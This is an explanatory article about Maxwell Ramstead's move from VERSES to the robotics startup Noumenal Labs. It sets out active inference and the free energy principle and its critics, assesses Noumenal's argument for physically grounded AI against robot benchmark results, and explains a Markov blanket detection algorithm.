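# Maxwell Ramstead's move from VERSES to Noumenal Labs

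## What is known about the move and the new company

Maxwell Ramstead is a theorist of the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how things that persist, such as cells and brains, stay synchronized with their surroundings. He worked at VERSES, a publicly traded AI company in Vancouver, and then co-founded the startup Noumenal Labs with the computational neuroscientist Jeff Beck and others. Noumenal announced itself publicly in January 2025. It began as a research company with many technical interests, and by 2026 it was hiring engineers to build software for remote-controlled outdoor robots.

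Both companies build on the same theory, so the theory comes first here.

### The shared theory

Bayesian inference is a rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Let s stand for some hidden state of the world and o for an observation. An agent starts with a prior, p(s), which is how probable it takes each state to be before looking. It also needs a likelihood, p(o | s), which is how probable the observation would be if that state were the true one. Bayes' rule combines them:

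p(s | o) = p(o | s) × p(s) / p(o)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the revised belief. p(o) is the probability of the observation, summed over all the states the agent considers possible. The prior and likelihood together make up a generative model, which is a probabilistic model of how hidden causes produce the data an agent observes.

Beck gives an example of a hidden cause in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Bayesian Brain, Scientific Method, and Models*, a podcast interview from December 2025. Each frame of a video of a moving ball shows the ball's position but not its momentum. Physicists posit momentum anyway, because a model that includes it can predict the next moment from the present one, without the earlier frames. Beck is agnostic about whether the universe really works like that or momentum is just a convenient choice of variable.

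Behavioural experiments on "cue combination" persuaded Beck that brains do something Bayesian. The experimenter gives a person two pieces of information about the same thing, such as a sight and a sound, and varies which is more reliable from trial to trial. People can't know in advance which cue to trust, yet they weight the two according to their reliability on that trial. In the textbook case, where the errors follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives each cue a weight proportional to one over the variance of its error, so a cue with twice the spread gets a quarter of the weight. Beck cautions that the results concern low-level sensory and motor tasks, and that people are optimal only relative to the information that reaches the brain from the screen. The experiments are therefore decent evidence about perception, but much weaker evidence about the best way to build a robot.

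Active inference extends the scheme from belief to action. It is a way to build or describe agents that choose actions by Bayesian inference, both to reach preferred outcomes and to reduce uncertainty. The aim of reducing uncertainty is its distinctive feature.

Suppose a mowing robot meets a grey patch in tall grass. It could be a rock, which would wreck the blade, or dead weeds. The robot's prior is 30% rock and 70% weeds. Rocks look grey from the front 80% of the time and weeds 20% of the time, so after seeing grey the robot should put the chance of a rock at 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. That is too high to mow and too low to skip the patch. The robot can also roll half a metre to the left and look again. From the side, a rock looks solid 90% of the time and weeds only 10%. If the patch looks solid, the probability of a rock rises to about 94%; if not, it drops to 16%. Moving sideways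 cuts no grass, so its only value is the information the robot gains, about half a bit on average. An active inference agent counts that value when it compares plans.

Two formulas sit behind this. Exact Bayesian inference is usually too expensive, because p(o) requires a sum over every possible hidden state. The agent therefore keeps an approximate belief, q(s), and adjusts it to make a quantity called variational free energy as small as it can:

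F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − log p(o)

D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the approximate belief is from the exact posterior. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. The other term, −log p(o), is the "surprise", which is larger for observations that are less probable under the model. So F can never fall below the surprise, and lowering F improves the agent's beliefs. The formula can also be rearranged to use only q and the generative model, so a computer can evaluate F without first knowing the exact posterior.

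For choosing between plans, the agent looks ahead and scores each one by its expected free energy:

G(plan) = −(expected information gain) − (expected log-probability of the outcomes under the agent's preferences)

Lower scores are better. The robot's sideways roll scores well on the first term but does nothing for the second. Mowing straight ahead scores well on the second term only if the patch is probably weeds.

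The free energy principle is a broader claim, that a system that persists can be described as if it models its surroundings and keeps its surprise low. In a second interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *VAEs Are Energy-Based Models?* (2026), Beck explains that a purist about the principle would see no structural difference between an agent and an object, only a difference in how sophisticated their internal states are. Because such a description fits a rock as well as a person, an engineer can't use it to decide which robot to build. Someone still has to choose a generative model and a set of preferences, and the success of a company working on active inference depends on that choice.

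### Dating the move

There is no known dated statement from Ramstead, Beck or VERSES about the departure, and so no public account of the reasons for it. Ramstead gave a VERSES address on a version of a paper dated January 2024. On 20 January 2025, Noumenal Labs announced itself on the social network Bluesky as "a new deep tech company" that was already hiring.

That leaves a window of about a year, and its start and end are uncertain because academics often keep an old address on a paper they wrote before changing jobs, and a company can exist for months before anyone announces it. The opening post also names no people. The first dated document to link Ramstead to Noumenal by name seems to be the company's *Noumenal Labs White Paper* of 20 February 2025 (Ramstead, Pattisapu and colleagues, 2025), which argues for grounding AI in the physical world. It lists Noumenal as the affiliation of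 all four authors. Ramstead also lists a post at University College London's Queen Square Institute of Neurology, and Beck lists one at Duke University's neurobiology department.

Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who originated the free energy principle, stayed at VERSES. On 23 December 2024, four weeks before Noumenal's first post, the company extended its exclusive contract with him as chief scientist for several years and added performance-based incentives (VERSES, 2024).

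VERSES has since announced, in *David T. Scott Appointed Interim CEO, Succeeding Gabriel René* (10 February 2026), that its founders, chief executive Gabriel René and "Global Brand Ambassador" Dan Mapes, have resigned from their posts and from the board "for personal reasons". In a later notice, signed by Scott as director and CEO, VERSES told investors that it was in a process that might or might not end in a transaction.

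### Who is at Noumenal

Ramstead and Beck had both done research at VERSES, but the affiliations listed on their papers don't show what either of them was in charge of there. Beck trained in mathematics. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that his doctorate at Northwestern University was on pattern formation in a kind of combustion in which nothing turns to gas.

Candice Pattisapu and Jason Fox are the white paper's other two authors. Both were at Noumenal within a month of its public debut, so they were at least early members. The white paper lists affiliations but no job titles, so it doesn't show whether either was a founder.

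It is also unclear who runs the company now. The most recent public trace of its leadership is one line in the Active Inference Institute's *June 2026 Newsletter* (2026), which reports that Dallas Magazine had profiled Pattisapu about "robot brain technology". The institute compiles its newsletter largely from updates that people in the field send in about themselves. A magazine could as easily profile a co-founder as a chief executive, so the item doesn't establish whether Pattisapu runs the company.

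Beck's current position is uncertain too. In the January 2026 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, he called geometric deep learning, a set of methods for building the symmetries of physical space into neural networks, "a big part of the stack", and he discussed "the physics discovery algorithm" as a project of his own. He seems to be still working on Noumenal's programme, but he names no employer in the opening part of either interview, and both may have been recorded well before they were released.

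Ramstead's position is a little better documented. *Five Fristonian Formulae*, an editorial he co-wrote with Parr, Pezzulo and others, lists him at both Noumenal Labs in Dallas and Queen Square.

The size of Noumenal's small team is unclear, in part because Patrick Huembeli may be either an employee or a consultant. Huembeli is a physicist who previously worked at Extropic, a company developing chips that use physical noise to carry out probabilistic calculations. He describes himself on his personal website as Noumenal's founding research engineer since 2025, but on his CV as a research consultant to the company from December 2025. He may have held the two roles in sequence, or one page may be out of date.

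### From time series to solar farms

In its first Bluesky post, Noumenal Labs listed four interests: modeling streams of several kinds of data that unfold at several speeds; finding objects and the laws they follow directly in such data, which it called "object-centered causal physics discovery"; systems that keep learning after deployment; and energy-based architectures. These architectures assign a number, the "energy", to each possible configuration of a system, with low numbers for plausible configurations. Beck told Machine Learning Street Talk that they differ from ordinary neural networks in that the training loss applies to the model's internal states as well as its outputs.

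The company's posts over the next two months were about research. In February it posted a blog essay on why AI should reason like a scientist. In March it posted an essay on gaps in active inference, then a preprint by Beck and Ramstead on discovering objects in data, and then an essay on reasoning by analogy. The account's tagline was "Collective Superintelligence at Scale".

Noumenal's first commercial project is "an autonomous solution for vegetation management on solar farms across Texas", according to *Noumenal Labs*, a profile on the site of Capital Factory, a Texas startup investor. The company's design partner and first customer is to be a business that the profile does not name but describes as the state's number one vegetation management company. The partner is struggling with labour shortages, costs and quality of service. Noumenal says it plans to start in markets that suit small,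 specialised robots and work up to humanoids.

The method depends on teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely. Noumenal wants the operator to keep the robot useful while producing data that trains it to need less help. According to Noumenal Labs' *Robotics Systems Research Engineer*, an undated job advertisement that was online in June 2026, the new hire would write the logic by which a robot and its operator share control and hand it back and forth. The hire would also feed the operators' actions into "probabilistic world models" (internal models of how an environment behaves, which an agent can use to predict and plan) and find where models trained on video or in simulation fail on real hardware.

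The advertisement also sets the goal of improving "operator-to-robot ratios", which the business probably depends on. A person steering one mower from an office saves little labour compared with riding it, but a person supervising ten would save a lot, provided that each mower can detect when it needs help and ask for it. This is the mowing robot's problem from earlier, with asking a human as an added option, so the turn to robotics is less of a break with the theory than the change of vocabulary suggests. Bayesian methods are supposed to be good at estimating uncertainty. Neither the profile nor the advertisement gives trial results, acreage or the number of robots, so they don't show whether Noumenal's version does this better than the alternatives.

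Noumenal has raised little money by the standards of the AI industry. Capital Factory puts the total at $1.4 million. It also lists a round with a goal of $1.5 million and nothing committed, but notes that the company is not currently raising capital. The advertised salary for the research engineer is $140,000 to $175,000 a year, so the $1.4 million would pay eight to ten such engineers for one year. Huembeli lists investor materials and fundraising strategy among his tasks for the company since December 2025, which suggests that Noumenal was at least preparing to raise more. He also lists work on matching its algorithms to probabilistic chips such as Extropic's, an ambitious side project for a company with so little funding. This work fits the profile's mention of algorithms "native to next generation hardware".

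Nearly all of this information comes from the company or people who work with it. The Capital Factory profile appears to be Noumenal's own text and is the only source for the solar-farm partnership and the $1.4 million in funding. The unnamed partner has not publicly confirmed the partnership, as far as is known, and no investor has publicly confirmed the funding. Information about the robotics programme comes from the same profile, the job advertisement and Huembeli's two accounts of his own work. These sources all describe a robotics company built on active inference, but they do not make clear how far its work has progressed.

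## Why Noumenal says AI must be grounded in the physical world

In Noumenal's white paper, Ramstead and colleagues base their case for working on the physical world on the grounding problem, the question of what links a system's internal symbols to the things they stand for. A dictionary explains "salty" with more words, but someone who has never tasted salt can't learn the taste from definitions. Ramstead and colleagues think today's AI systems are in roughly that position. They want to replace these systems, which they call "word models" because they map images, sounds and other data onto a space of words, with models of the physical world.

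Their argument has four premises:

1. Anything that persists in an environment must come to model that environment.
2. Humans persisted in a world of everyday-sized objects, so human thought rests on an intuitive physics of objects.
3. Language is a poor record of both the world and thought.
4. A machine that is to understand people and produce new knowledge therefore needs the same physical footing.

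Noumenal's engineering depends mostly on premise 4. Premise 1 has the most mathematics behind it and is probably the weakest.

### Persistence and modelling

Ramstead and colleagues present premise 1 as the result of an analysis, "not mere speculation". They say a single-celled creature must model the relevant chemistry around it, or it would respond wrongly to changes and die. They cite "On Bayesian mechanics", a 2023 paper that Ramstead wrote with the mathematician Dalton Sakthivadivel and others, as support.

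"Model" has two senses here. In the strong sense, part of the cell represents the chemistry, as a map represents a town. In the weak sense, an outside observer can write equations in which the cell's insides look like an estimate of the chemistry. Only the strong sense would help an engineer decide what to put inside a machine.

The derivation begins with a system that changes by a fixed rule plus random noise. Theorists divide its variables into external (ψ), sensory (s), active (a) and internal (λ). The sensory and active variables form the boundary between inside and outside, the Markov blanket. In the long run the system spends a stable share of its time in each state, which gives a probability distribution, p*. The theorists then define a free energy:

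F(s, a, λ) = −ln p*(s, a, λ) + D[q(ψ | λ) ‖ p*(ψ | s, a, λ)]

Like the variational free energy of an agent, this is a surprise plus a mismatch. Here q is the "belief" about the outside that theorists read off from the internal variables. If the internal and active variables always move according to the slope of F, and the mismatch D is zero, the system behaves as if its internal variables were doing Bayesian inference about the outside.

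In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) proved by counterexample that the version of this derivation Friston published in 2013 fails. Some systems satisfy the stated assumptions, yet no q that depends only on the internal variables satisfies the equations. Even where a suitable q exists, the derivation shows only that the mismatch has stopped changing, and a clock that is always ten minutes slow has an unchanging error too. The theorem holds if q can also depend on the sensory and active variables, but then one can simply define q as the correct posterior, which makes the theorem trivial.

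Some later versions of the principle add an assumption that rules out certain circulating flows across the boundary. Biehl and colleagues combined this assumption with the original ones about which variables influence which. They found that the active variables could no longer directly affect the outside, and the sensory variables could no longer directly affect the inside, so an organism's eyes, for example, could affect its brain only through its muscles.

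*Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) answered that some of the points were correct but "none confound the FEP".

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, then tested the theory on about the simplest systems that could satisfy it, which were linear, noisy and weakly coupled. The required conditions held only for a very narrow range of parameters, which required a symmetry between perception and action that would be highly unusual in a living thing. The derivation also gives only the average push on a system when its boundary is in a given state, but what one system does next depends on its history too. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to the claim that a population's actions maximise fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what one animal will do.

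Ramstead and Sakthivadivel responded in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022). A month later, in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), Sakthivadivel granted that the critics' derivations were largely correct and that the usual version of the principle was inappropriate for certain simple systems. Sakthivadivel did not think this was fatal to the principle, and conjectured that a version about whole paths, rather than momentary states, would restore its explanatory power. This is a sensible approach, since paths contain the history that Aguilera and colleagues found missing. But it was a conjecture, and even if it proved entirely correct, it might support only the weak sense of "model".

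Beck seems fairly comfortable with the weak sense. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Dr. Jeff Beck* (2026), a transcript of the January 2026 interview, he says that a lot of this kind of description is "as if". From the outside, nobody can tell a system that plans from one that maps inputs to the same outputs. Beck would call the system an agent if a planning model explained its behaviour with, say, 40 parameters and the plain mapping needed far more. That is a reasonable way to choose a description, but it doesn't show that whatever persists must contain a model.

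None of this counts against Noumenal's robots. Biehl and colleagues point out that their objections don't apply to work that assumes from the start that an agent minimises free energy, as an engineer does when building such an agent.

### The physics of everyday objects

Premise 2 narrows the claim from models in general to models of objects. A cell lives among molecules, while a person lives among rocks, balls and other people. Ramstead and colleagues argue that evolution therefore gave brains simple physical models of such things, then reused those models in larger and larger combinations. For example, a thrown rock follows an arc, hits the water and makes a ripple, and a Rube Goldberg machine is a long chain of such events. As evidence, they cite the good physical intuition of very young children and people's habit of explaining hard ideas with familiar objects, such as curved spacetime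 with a heavy ball on a rubber mat.

They conclude from this that machines should be built out of small physical models instead of artificial neurons. They propose copying the structure of those models from the best scientific models of everyday-scale things, because they see science as a formalised version of ordinary thought.

The psychology is plausible, and the evidence about children supports it whether or not premise 1 is true. The design rule is less convincing. Whatever object models people have run on neurons, so networks of neurons can evidently support them. Ramstead and colleagues also write that science advanced only when people created a mathematical language more precise than "our internal models of reality". If so, evolution gave people models that work well enough, and the structure of physics may be a poor guide to how thought is structured.

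### What language leaves out

In the white paper, Ramstead and colleagues criticise language because most species manage without it and because people's explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable and often rationalisations after the fact. They also consider language to be at least three degrees removed from the reality it describes.

In a joint podcast interview in June 2025, Ramstead and Jason Fox argued that language models are "stuck in data space", meaning that they process patterns in data without understanding the world that generated the data. Ramstead compared the models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows on a wall. They also discussed humans as the grounding for language models, presumably because people supply the only link to reality by writing the text and connecting the output to actual things.

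In a separate interview that year, Beck called language a thin, lossy summary of a richer internal model. He cited work by the neuroscientist Markus Meister, who put human information output at roughly 10 bits per second. This is weaker evidence against language models than it seems, because the limit applies to a single speaker, while a model learns from the writing of a great many people, who together have described most everyday objects many times.

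The cave comparison has a different problem, because it applies to everyone. A brain receives only nerve signals, and Ramstead and colleagues concede in the white paper that people experience the world only indirectly. But a person, unlike a chained prisoner, can push something and see what happens. So the serious version of the complaint is about action, and if it is right, a model of this kind should do badly at controlling a body.

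### GPT-6 Astra on simulated and real robots

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model that takes in camera images as well as text, but it is still a "word model" in Noumenal's broad sense. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Cai, Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 12 simulated benchmarks and then on eight real robots, without further training.

For most of the simulated tasks, the model first used recorded demonstrations to write notes, reference movements and small programs for itself. On four humanoid tasks, this preparation raised its success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%. With this preparation and up to ten times the usual number of steps, its success rate was above 95% on several sets of tabletop and humanoid tasks, 87.3% on a benchmark for dexterous hands, and 81.9% on RoboDojo, a harder set of tabletop tasks.

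These conditions were generous because a simulator waits while the model computes. RoboDojo's standard limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, but the model averaged 55 minutes of computation, a delay that would make a mower useless if it happened at every grey patch.

Cai and colleagues also compared GPT-6 Astra with π0.5, a smaller model that other researchers had built specifically to control robots. Even after extra training on RoboDojo, π0.5 succeeded only 7% of the time, against 16% for GPT-6 Astra without demonstrations and 30% with them. Combining the two models worked best, with a success rate of 54%. In that setup, π0.5 proposed movements, and GPT-6 Astra, with its demonstrations, approved or changed them before the robot moved.

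On the real robots, the model had no demonstrations, only human-written instructions on things like joint limits and camera positions. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials. It folded cloth in 2 of 4 trials on one arm and completed 9 of 23 navigation and search trials on a wheeled robot. It failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug.

The most awkward result for Noumenal comes from a test in which GPT-6 Astra had to insert a flower into a vase with a two-armed robot. The camera on the arm holding the flower showed only the stem, so the model moved the free arm until that arm's camera showed the mouth of the vase, then completed the insertion. Ramstead and colleagues call actions that resolve uncertainty, such as the mowing robot's sideways roll, the "critical value add" of active inference over a rival method. GPT-6 Astra took such an action with no demonstration to copy.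 This was one episode, so it doesn't establish a success rate, but it shows that a system without Noumenal's kind of architecture can seek out missing information before it acts.

The vase example is also relevant to Noumenal's plan to train robots on the actions of remote operators. Cai and colleagues note that recorded demonstrations rarely contain such camera moves, because the operator usually watches the scene directly. Noumenal's recordings will be more useful if its operators have to rely on the robot's cameras.

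Other results are more favourable to the company. On a robot with human-like hands, the model failed at all three grasps, then succeeded at all three after a person wrote grasping movements for it. That fits the idea that humans provide the grounding, although on another robot the model wrote its own guide to the hardware from the manufacturer's documents and live sensor tests. In simulation, the model also scored higher with commands that gave a direction and distance (18%) than with joint angles (10%), which suggests that its knowledge is closer to a verbal description of movement than to the mechanics of a body.

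Cai and colleagues also had the model control a robot in a simulated flat where time kept running. It kept pushing an unfamiliar tap that it should have turned, while the sink overflowed. It opened a fridge from a spot where the door blocked its free arm from reaching the bacon. It correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but acted so late that the egg charred. These episodes were few, but they are failures at the everyday physics in premise 2.

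A model of this kind can therefore act competently in the physical world, though it may still lack a fast, reliable grasp of how objects behave. Noumenal has published no results on these benchmarks, so it is unknown whether its approach would provide that grasp.

The June 2025 interview also has a segment titled "There Is No General Intelligence", and the white paper similarly describes intelligence in nature as a "highly specialized product" of a creature's niche. If the claim is that every body and task needs its own model, GPT-6 Astra is strong evidence against it, because the same model controlled single arms, wheeled machines and a humanoid. If the claim is only that no system is good at everything, the 11 failed plugs are consistent with it, but hardly anyone would disagree.

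Beck also requires an agent to be physical, which no benchmark could test. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that a perfect simulation of him on a computer would not be an agent unless someone put it in his body. GPT-6 Astra would seem to meet his requirement for a body whenever someone connects it to a robot.

### New mathematics

Premise 4 is also about new knowledge. Ramstead and colleagues want machines that "reason and act like little scientists", forming hypotheses and choosing experiments to test them. They grant that generative AI predicts impressively, but think it uses far too many parameters to give people a usable explanation.

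In 2025 Beck said he would not call a language model intelligent until it produced something new, rather than a recombination of its training data. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. No mathematician had found the answer, so the model could not have copied it from its training data.

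Like every human proof, the disproof must use known mathematics somewhere. Calling it a recombination for that reason sets a test that no mathematician could pass, which is no use for judging language models. AI companies now also train these systems on problems with checkable answers, which does make them more than predictors of text, but that training doesn't involve handling physical objects such as rocks either. By Beck's standard, at least one such system now counts as intelligent, and it doesn't seem to have needed the physical grounding in premise 4. Mathematicians could also follow and check the disproof, so in at least one field a machine can share new knowledge with people without reasoning in terms of everyday objects.

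Ramstead and colleagues can reply that the white paper's claim concerns "the human world". Mathematics is unusual because people can check a proof without running an experiment. To learn whether weeds grow back faster under one kind of solar panel, somebody has to plant, cut and measure. A system that misjudges how the equipment or the plants behave will choose bad experiments, however good it is at proofs. This part of premise 4 still holds and is a good reason to connect AI to robots and laboratories, but it doesn't settle whether the AI should represent the world as a collection of objects.

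## How Noumenal proposes to find objects in data

A camera gives a robot pixels, with no marks to show where a rock ends and the grass begins. Noumenal wants its machines to identify objects from the statistics of the data. Its method starts from the idea that an object's inside affects everything else only through the object's boundary. The formal version of that boundary is called a Markov blanket.

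### Markov blankets

Split the variables of a system into the surroundings (s), the boundary (b) and the inside (z). The boundary is a Markov blanket if it is the smallest set of variables for which

p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) × p(z | b)

Once you know the state of the boundary, observing the surroundings gives you no more information about the inside, and vice versa.

Take the temperatures outdoors, in a house wall and in the room behind it. Suppose that outdoor heat reaches the room only through the wall, that all three temperatures follow bell curves, and that neighbours in this chain have a correlation of 0.8. The outdoor and room temperatures then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so a thermometer in the garden is a fair guide to the room. The partial correlation, which is what remains after allowing for the wall, is

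(0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8) / √[(1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.8²)] = 0 / 0.36 = 0

So if you know the wall's temperature, the garden thermometer adds no information about the room's temperature, and the wall is a Markov blanket for the room. Suppose someone opens a window, and the correlation between outdoors and the room rises to 0.73 while the other two correlations stay the same. The partial correlation becomes 0.09 / 0.36 = 0.25, so the wall alone is no longer a blanket.

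Real walls warm slowly, so the room's temperature also depends on how warm the wall was an hour ago, and one reading of the wall is not enough. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, therefore define the blanket over whole histories. They assume that the system changes according to

ds/dt = f_s(s, b) + noise

db/dt = f_b(s, b, z) + noise

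dz/dt = f_z(b, z) + noise

The first equation doesn't include the inside, and the third doesn't include the surroundings. If you know the boundary's full history, the inside and the surroundings behave like separate systems driven by the same known force. Systems like this don't generally have a blanket in their long-run distribution of momentary states, which is close to the problem Aguilera and colleagues had found in older versions of the theory.

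### Object types and interactions

In the white paper, Ramstead and colleagues use an object's boundary to define what kind of thing it is, as well as where it ends. A basketball bounces in a certain way and can be held or thrown, and a model of it can leave out its polymer chains. A volume of ideal gas contains a vast number of particles, but its temperature, pressure and density sum up its effects on its surroundings. Any two of these are enough, since the ideal gas law gives the third. The label "volume of gas" is useful because it lets a model predict those effects without the position of each particle.

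Beck and Ramstead define two objects as strongly equivalent if the histories of their boundaries have the same statistics, and weakly equivalent if only the long-run statistics match. The boundary's behaviour reflects what happens on both sides of it, so an object's type depends on its environment. Strictly, a basketball on the Moon would be a different type of object from the same ball on Earth.

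Dividing the world into objects should also make interactions simpler to model. A scene with 100 objects has 4,950 pairs, but only a few interact at any moment. Ramstead and colleagues propose to keep a graph of the current interactions and update it as they begin and end.

Noumenal also wants a common format for interactions, so that a machine can predict what happens when two familiar objects meet for the first time. In mechanics, that format is force. Without a common format, a machine dealing with 20 types of object would have to learn how 210 kinds of pair interact, including pairs of the same type. With forces, it needs only 20 sets of rules, one for how each type exerts and responds to them.

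This works well for a mower blade and a rock, but it is less clear how it would work for a mower and a person shouting at it to stop. The white paper treats force as a special case of information transfer and allows the "forces" to become more complex as the objects do, but it describes this only in outline.

### The detection algorithm

Markov blankets are too common to identify objects on their own. For example, any stretch of an unlit fuse has one. There are also too many candidates to check one by one, since even 20 elements with three possible labels each can be labelled in about 3.5 billion ways.

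Much of the earlier literature limited the possible blankets by requiring each one to consist of the same elements over time. That rules out a flame, which moves along the fuse while the fuel stays put. Beck and Ramstead instead use Occam's razor, preferring the labels that give the simplest account of how the whole system behaves. They acknowledge that Occam's razor comes from outside the free energy principle.

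The data are a list of measurements, y_i(t), for each element i at each time t. An element can be a ball, a particle or a fixed location. The algorithm gives it a label, ω_i(t), which is S for surroundings, B for boundary or Z for inside. It also gives each of the three regions a few summary variables, collected in x = (s, b, z). The version that Beck and Ramstead tested has three equations:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + c + noise

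probabilities for ω_i(t+1) = T ω_i(t)

y_i(t) = C_ω x(t) + d_ω + noise

The first equation is the law of motion. Its matrix, with semicolons between the rows, is

A = [A_ss, A_sb, 0; A_bs, A_bb, A_bz; 0, A_zb, A_zz]

The two zeros prevent the inside and the surroundings from affecting each other directly.

The second equation lets labels change. If a mower drives across a patch of field, the patch goes from surroundings to boundary to inside, and then back again. A molecule that enters a cell does the same. If labels were fixed, the algorithm could not follow an object that moves past fixed sensors or replaces its material. T also has zeros, which prevent an element from going directly from surroundings to inside, so measurements must be frequent enough to catch the element at the boundary.

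The third equation connects the summary variables to the measurements. C_ω picks out the variables for the element's own region, so an inside element depends only on z. A region can have several "roles", because burnt and unburnt fuse are both surroundings but give very different readings.

To fit all this, the algorithm approximates the posterior by q(x) q(ω) q(Θ), where Θ stands for the parameters, including A and T. It then lowers the variational free energy, which for this model is

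F = D[q(x, ω, Θ) ‖ p(x, ω, Θ)] − E_q[log p(y | x, ω, Θ)]

The first term penalizes moving away from the prior, and the second rewards a good fit. Together they apply Occam's razor, because an extra variable is worth having only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

The algorithm can't solve for everything at once, so it alternates. It estimates the summary variables from its current labels, then updates the labels with

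log q(ω) = E[log p(y, x, ω | Θ)] + constant

where the average is over its current beliefs about x and Θ. It repeats these two steps, updates the parameters, and starts again. Different starting points can lead to different answers, so Beck and Ramstead ran each simulation at least ten times and reported the run with the best score.

When there are several objects, each has its own boundary and interior, but they all share one environment and can affect each other only through it. This version does not include the white paper's changing graph of direct interactions.

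### Four simulations

Beck and Ramstead tried the algorithm on four simulated systems. One was Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls, started with zero to three balls pulled aside. Most often, the algorithm labelled the swinging balls as the object and the nearly still ones as the surroundings, and the boundary appeared only briefly, during collisions. In the next most common result, it labelled the still balls as the boundary, with the object swinging on one side and the "surroundings" on the other. The paper's only comparison with another method is with an older one of Friston's, which uses the forces between the balls and gives the balls fixed labels. That method found a single object centred on the middle ball however the balls moved.

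The largest test used 200 simulated burns of a fuse, with the temperature, fuel and oxidizer measured at 200 places and 800 moments. The algorithm labelled the flame as the object, the front and back of the reaction zone as the boundary, and the rest of the fuse as surroundings. When a flame went out, the object disappeared. The algorithm reduced 600 measurements per moment to about six variables. Some runs labelled the burnt fuse as the object instead, but those runs scored worse. Oddly, the variable for the surroundings tracked the flame's position, while the inside variable tracked the heat it released.

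The Lorenz attractor is a chaotic system whose path loops around two centres and switches between them irregularly. The data for it were the position of a single point. The algorithm labelled the point "object" while it circled one centre, "surroundings" while it circled the other, and "boundary" in between. Since the data contain only one point, these labels describe phases of its behaviour.

The last test used Particle Lenia, an artificial-life simulation in which particles attract and repel each other until they form something like a cell. Beck and Ramstead allowed for 11 objects and the algorithm used five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. The algorithm relabelled the membrane when it grew rotating arms, and eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing labels. Relabelling could help a biologist mark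 stages of development. But a mower needs to recognise a rock as the same object whether it is wet or dry, and an algorithm that relabels things when their behaviour changes might lose track of it.

In all four cases, Beck and Ramstead judged success by whether the labels made sense to a person. They give no accuracy scores and use no real-world data. They say that this version "cannot be relied upon for prediction". Its law of motion is linear, so it treats any nonlinear behaviour as noise, and without fresh data its labels soon drift towards fixed probabilities regardless of what is happening. They planned to fix this with models that switch between several linear laws.

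This is a serious limitation for Noumenal because an active inference robot chooses between plans by predicting their results. The published algorithm couldn't steer a mower through a field, though it might help label a recording of one.

*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) extends the algorithm to product design. A cup's most statistically natural surface may not make it a good cup, so Possati adds a penalty for missing the designer's requirements. When the data are weak, those requirements largely determine what type of object the algorithm finds. This work is also a proof of concept in simulation. No one, including Noumenal, appears to have published a test of the algorithm on real video or a robot.

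### Agency by degrees

Beck sees an agent as only a more sophisticated object. In January 2026 he told Machine Learning Street Talk that the extra sophistication lies in internal states that represent things over very long time scales and in responses that depend on context. He would therefore fit the ordinary object model to an agent and see how sophisticated its internal states had to be to produce its behaviour.

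To measure this, he suggests something like transfer entropy, which is how much the past of one series, X, helps to predict another, Y, beyond what Y's own past already tells you:

TE(X→Y) = H(Y now | past Y) − H(Y now | past Y and past X)

H is uncertainty. If a mower turns only when it bumps into things, only the last moment of its sensor data helps to predict its steering. If a second mower avoids a rock it found hours earlier, data from that time help too. Beck dislikes thresholds for agency, so he would say only that the second mower has more of it than the first.

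But long memory can't be enough to make something an agent. A glacier's speed can depend on decades of snowfall, and few people would call a glacier an agent. The distinction would have to rely mostly on context-dependence, which is harder to define.

Inferring agency from the internal states also has a problem. With a single object, the algorithm treats the inside and the surroundings alike, and swapping s and z leaves the pattern of zeros in A unchanged. The algorithm could therefore label one swinging ball in the cradle the object and the other the surroundings for no physical reason. Someone has to say which side is the agent before anyone can measure the agent's internal states.

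### Whether the boundaries are real

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced Markov blankets, used them as a tool for statistical inference. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue that theorists of the free energy principle have mistaken this tool for a physical boundary, as if a map's contour lines were marked on the ground. They call the tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed boundary a "Friston blanket".

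The main example is the knee-jerk reflex. Either a command from the brain or a tap from a doctor's hammer can make neurons in the spine fire and the leg kick. Once you know that the neurons fired, learning about the tap makes a command less likely. The hammer therefore carries information about the command and belongs to the command's Markov blanket, even though it is in the doctor's hand. When the modeller includes more detail by adding the tendon between the hammer and the neurons, the boundary moves and the hammer drops out of the blanket.

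In *The empire strikes back*, a reply written when he was already at VERSES, Ramstead (2021) argued that both kinds of blanket are the same mathematical object in different settings, much as the number 1 is the same in the integers and the reals. He also described the free energy principle as physics rather than metaphysics, and its models as useful fictions. This position is hard to reconcile with a 2019 paper he co-wrote, which Bruineberg and colleagues quote as stating that its claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "are ontological". Ramstead answered that his critics had misunderstood the project, which was to build testable models of boundaries.

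The detection algorithm fits the modest reading. Beck and Ramstead write that their labels need no metaphysical significance and are good if they help with prediction and compression. Their results support this, since the same cradle produced two different boundaries. In a commentary published with Bruineberg and colleagues' paper, Rorot, Korbak and colleagues argued that exact methods defeat the purpose because they need the system's full equations in advance. They called for rough methods that work from data, and the algorithm is such a method. In *Maps and territories, smoke, and mirrors*, Friston (2022) considered whether any one blanket is privileged. Occam's razor gives a practical answer, but that answer depends on the data and the kind of model that someone has chosen.

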